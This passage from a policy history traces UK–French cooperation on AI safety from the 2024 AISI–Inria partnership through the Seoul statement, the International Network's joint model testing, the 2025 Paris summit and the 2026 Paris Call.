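Germany and Britain published a joint statement on 30 June. The text, reproduced in the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce's *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*, names the ministries and institutes involved and commits them to share best practice on evaluation and align their research priorities. DG Trésor's *Brèves numériques* (2026) pointed out that it contained no funding figure or precise timetable.

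France made its own agreement with Germany on 17 July. The two governments agreed that INESIA and its German counterpart would share best practices and build up their abilities by exchanging knowledge and expertise (Franco-German Ministerial Council, 2026). The same document mentions Inria separately, for its AI research with the German institute DFKI. France thus assigned cooperation on AI safety to INESIA and ordinary research cooperation to Inria, a division that did not exist when Britain chose a French partner in February 2024.

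*Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to create the institute, and that by early August a ministry spokesperson had said exchanges with its French and British counterparts were under way. By that summer, public texts described cooperation on AI safety between Britain and Germany and between France and Germany, but no comparable text described the cooperation between AISI and INESIA.

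### An empty announcement or a useful opening?

There is a good case that the 2024 partnership was little more than an announcement. It had no published programme or budget, and AISI left it out of a list of its recent work less than three months later. An announcement was also attractive at the time because Britain wanted to show that the work begun at Bletchley Park would continue, France had a summit to prepare, and the two ministers were already meeting about research. AISI's new partnership with INESIA in 2025 also suggests that the governments did not think the Inria link was enough.

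A more generous view is that the partnership took few resources and started a relationship before France had a suitable institute. AISI was still too small to support a large joint programme. Inria turned out to be a sensible choice, since it signed the evaluation agreement with LNE within three months and became a founding member of INESIA within a year. British officials who had got to know Inria's AI researchers would already have had contacts inside the new body. The 2025 partnership and Kendall's later mention of France are consistent with this view.

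But the evidence for the generous view is mostly that INESIA and the July 2025 partnership came after the link with Inria. No public account of either credits that link, and France had other reasons to create an evaluation institute and cooperate with Britain. Germany's example also counts against this view, because it reached a published agreement with Britain 22 days after deciding to create its institute, with no known earlier partnership like the one with Inria. The early link may have made later cooperation with France easier, but it was probably not necessary.

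## From the partnership to the Paris summit of February 2025

### A safety summit becomes an action summit

In February 2024 the UK government presented its partnership with Inria as preparation for an "AI Safety Summit" that France was then due to host before the end of the year. British ministers expected the summit to take forward the agreement on testing frontier models that governments and companies had reached at Bletchley Park.

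The French meeting got a new name and a later date. In a declaration published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, leaders at the AI summit in Seoul wrote that they looked forward to an "AI Action Summit" in France. The declaration was dated 21 May 2024, less than twelve weeks after the two science ministers met in London. Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit, so Sunak's government had accepted the new title before it lost power in July. The Paris summit took place on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair.

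The French organisers built the Paris summit around five themes: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety came under trust. According to Campus France, the agency that promotes French higher education abroad, the organisers wanted to improve international action on AI "serving the general interest" and to create "a framework of shared trust" so that people could take full advantage of the technology. They treated safety as a condition for using AI widely, whereas at Bletchley Park it had been the reason for meeting. The programme lasted almost a week and included science days, a cultural weekend and about a hundred side events, on subjects such as democracy, the manipulation of information and AI's environmental impact.

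Joint safety research could still have contributed to a summit of this kind. But British and French officials and researchers also had three larger channels for working together on AI safety that year, so any contribution from the AISI–Inria partnership is hard to isolate.

### The Seoul statement

Ten countries, including Britain and France, and the EU signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), which expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". The signatories said they might share information about models' capabilities and risks, monitor harms and incidents, create evaluations together and set up shared technical resources. This list covered most of what AISI and Inria could have been expected to do together, and nine other signatories could take part.

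The signatories did not mention any bilateral agreement. In their press release, *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*, British ministers wrote that Britain had already begun to work with similar bodies through "a landmark agreement with the United States". They did not mention the French partnership, which they had also called "landmark" in February. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, likewise traced the Seoul statement to earlier bilateral agreements, giving the example of an April 2024 deal between the EU's AI Office and the American AI Safety Institute.

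### The International Network and its first joint test

The network planned in Seoul first met in San Francisco in November 2024. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement but did not join at that stage, and the US government announced in September that Kenya would be the last member for the time being. The network then consisted of nine countries and the EU. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International* presents the meeting as a step "on the road to the AI Action Summit". The members announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, a joint statement on assessing risks, and the results of their first joint test.

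It is unclear who represented France. The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described the members as AI safety institutes and "government mandated offices", but listed France only as a country. INESIA, the French evaluation institute, was not announced until ten weeks later. Inria and the testing laboratory LNE were probably the best-qualified candidates, since they had signed their agreement on AI evaluation that May.

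The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the joint test in October and November 2024, and their experts met weekly. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how the three institutes tested Meta's openly available Llama 3.1 405B on three public benchmarks, which covered school mathematics (GSM8K), reading comprehension with some unanswerable questions (SQuAD2.0), and performance in 14 languages (MMMLU). The institutes knew that at least the first two were probably too easy to tell good models apart, but they wanted to find out whether different teams testing the same model would get the same result.

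| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, first results | 89.9% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| GSM8K, after correction | 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| SQuAD2.0 (F1 score) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

In the mathematics test, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, but their scores still differed by more than five percentage points. They shared their code and read the model's answers together. The gap came from differences in how their software extracted the final answer and how much text they allowed the model to write. Singapore's score rose by more than six points after the teams fixed these differences.

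In the reading test, the teams deliberately varied their prompts. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving its instructions. Its score was more than nine points higher than the British team's. Only the Americans ran the language test, in which the model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili.

These results matter to any government that wants to rely on another's tests, though they do not concern dangerous capabilities. A gap of several points between two countries' results can come entirely from the test software. The institutes hoped the exercise would inform discussion at the Paris summit.

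In February 2024, the British government presented its partnership with Inria as a way for France to join safety testing with the United States and Singapore. Nine months later, Britain and those two countries led the first joint test. France had at most a supporting role. The other members gave input and discussed the preliminary findings, so French experts may have contributed. France took a larger part in later exercises.

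### The International AI Safety Report

Yoshua Bengio's team published the first *International AI Safety Report* on 29 January 2025, less than two weeks before the Paris summit. Governments had commissioned the review at Bletchley Park, and AISI served as its secretariat. It was the main scientific text on AI safety prepared for the summit.

The report is also the clearest example of AISI and Inria staff working on the same project, although the best evidence comes from the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Carina Prunkl of Inria is one of that edition's two lead writers, and Gaël Varoquaux, also of Inria, is a senior adviser. The secretariat includes nine people from AISI, alongside staff from Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. France and Britain are among the more than 30 countries and international organisations that nominated members of the expert panel.

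This cooperation probably did not depend on the bilateral partnership. The second edition appeared a year after the Paris summit, and more than 100 experts from many institutions contributed to it. Bengio and the ministers who wrote the forewords traced the project to Bletchley Park and did not mention any agreement between AISI and Inria. The writers had full control over the content, so the two Inria researchers were not there to represent French policy.

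### The Paris declaration and Britain's refusal

The leaders' declaration in Paris on "inclusive and sustainable" AI had 61 signatories, including China, France, Germany and India, according to Dawn's *UK, US refuse to sign AI declaration* (2025). Their priorities included making AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". They praised the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but agreed no new tests or risk limits for frontier models. The law firm Pinsent Masons described the outcome as a "pro AI adoption" approach and a change of emphasis from Bletchley Park.

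Britain and the United States refused to sign the leaders' declaration. Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, did not attend and sent the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, as LBC's *UK appears not to have signed leaders’ declaration at AI summit* reports. Downing Street said the text lacked "practical clarity" on how the world should govern AI and did not address "harder questions" about national security, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*. A spokesperson said Britain would only sign up to initiatives in its national interest, according to a Reuters story by Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill.

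Many people suspected that Britain was following Washington, which had reportedly objected to the wording on "sustainable and inclusive AI". Downing Street denied any connection, and the two governments made different arguments in public. JD Vance, the American vice president, wanted policies for growth to come before safety and warned in Paris that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Britain complained that the declaration was too vague and too weak on security. This position makes sense for the country that founded AISI, but it would also have suited a government that wanted to avoid a quarrel with the new Trump administration.

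French officials played down the split. The Élysée, the French president's office, said more countries might sign in the hours after the event. Macron defended regulation against Vance's criticism, saying "we need these rules for AI to move forward". The harshest comments came from people who had wanted more on safety. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic and a former safety researcher, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking organisation Full Fact, criticised the British government for refusing to sign.

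### From "Safety" to "Security"

Three days after the summit, on 14 February 2025, Kyle renamed AISI the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office. It would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech.

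This narrowed the institute's original remit, which had included manipulation and biased outputs among AI's effects on society. It also moved AISI further from the Paris agenda, which gave a lot of space to those effects. AISI's technical work changed less than its name, because it had tested whether models could help with weapons and cyberattacks from the start. It also kept working on how to control advanced models, and launched its Alignment Project five months later.

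The new name matched Britain's stated reason for refusing to sign, and the timing made the two decisions look like one policy. The change did not rule out work with France, since INESIA was also concerned with security.

### Did the partnership lead to Paris?

The best evidence that the partnership contributed to the summit comes from the British government's own statements, which show that ministers announced it with the summit in mind. Both institutes were also close to the preparations. AISI ran the secretariat of the scientific report, and Inria joined INESIA, which the French government launched ten days before the summit opened. Their staff probably discussed the summit at some point.

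But the contributions that can be documented all came through multilateral channels. The Seoul statement, the International Network and the scientific report would very likely have existed without the partnership, and British and French experts would have met through all three. British ministers credited the American agreement in Seoul, and they had a strong incentive to mention the French one too if it had produced anything they could show.

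The partnership also failed if Britain hoped it would keep frontier safety at the centre of the French summit. The word "safety" disappeared from the summit's title within twelve weeks, and Britain would not sign the final text. Blaming AISI or Inria would be unfair, because heads of government decided the agenda and the declaration, and Britain changed its governing party between the partnership and the summit. Two research bodies with no published budget for joint work had little influence over any of this.

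The quarrel does not seem to have damaged relations between the specialists. The two governments announced the partnership between AISI and INESIA in July 2025, and both countries stayed in the International Network. The 2024 partnership seems to have been a formal part of the preparations for Paris, with no visible effect on what happened there.

### The Network after Paris

After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the Network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members wanted to concentrate on the science of testing, which was easier to agree on than policy because the American government had raised objections in Paris but remained a member.

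In February 2026 the members published a list of agreed points in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed, for instance, that evaluators should state their purpose in advance, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, and report how uncertain their results are. They had not settled what evaluators should do first when money and staff are short, or how much evaluators should publish about dangerous capabilities.

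INESIA wrote about how to set priorities in evaluation. It advised evaluators to first ask what decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision, then to run cheap tests and look deeper only where those find a signal. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) presents this advice alongside papers from the Canadian and Singaporean institutes. The contribution is modest, but it is a named piece of French work published for a network that Britain coordinates, and the 2024 partnership has no comparable work to its name.

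The members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guide to best practice, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It is for outside evaluators who run existing tests and have software, often another AI model, grade the answers. Several recommendations deal with problems that the three institutes had met in 2024:

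- Evaluators should use the same scoring rules and graders for every model they compare.
- They should record each change to their prompts and how it affected the results.
- They should check automatic grades against human judgement on a representative sample.
- They should avoid tests that are too easy or too hard to distinguish between models, and consider whether a model saw the questions during training.

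The guide does not cover tests of safeguards, AI agents, or whether AI helps people carry out harmful tasks. It also leaves out how likely a model is to behave in a certain way and how to interpret results. These are some of the hardest parts of AI safety testing, and AISI does several of them itself. The members chose automated tests because new evaluators will probably start with them. The members plan to give particular attention to agents next.

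### The Paris Call of November 2026

On 9 November 2026, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, Macron brought together about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers, in Paris and by video. They produced the Paris Call for AI safety and security, which put safety back in the title of a French initiative.

This time Britain signed, although the early lists did not include it. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), with the Call open to more. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, had joined Macron's discussion and offered AISI's expertise, but *PM call with President Macron of France* (UK Prime Minister's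 Office, 2026) does not mention a signature. Some press reports therefore left Britain out.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI were among the companies that signed. The first list also included four civil society groups, among them Bengio's LawZero. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion.

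The Call is much more specific about evaluation than the 2025 declaration. Governments, researchers and developers committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared standards and tools. They gave priority to risks from cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing protocols and results. Developers promised to disclose their models' known risks, to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and to build in ways of shutting models down.

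The signatories set no deadline or penalties and did not decide who would run the repository. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call had no means of enforcement, and Stanciuc pointed out that it sets no shared risk limits. But a common format for results would address a problem shown by the 2024 joint test, and the signatories expect the International Network to help make results comparable.

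They also listed the earlier efforts they were building on. The list included the companies' safety commitments in Seoul, a G7 meeting in Evian and a debate at the UN Security Council, but not the Paris summit of 2025 or the partnership between AISI and Inria.
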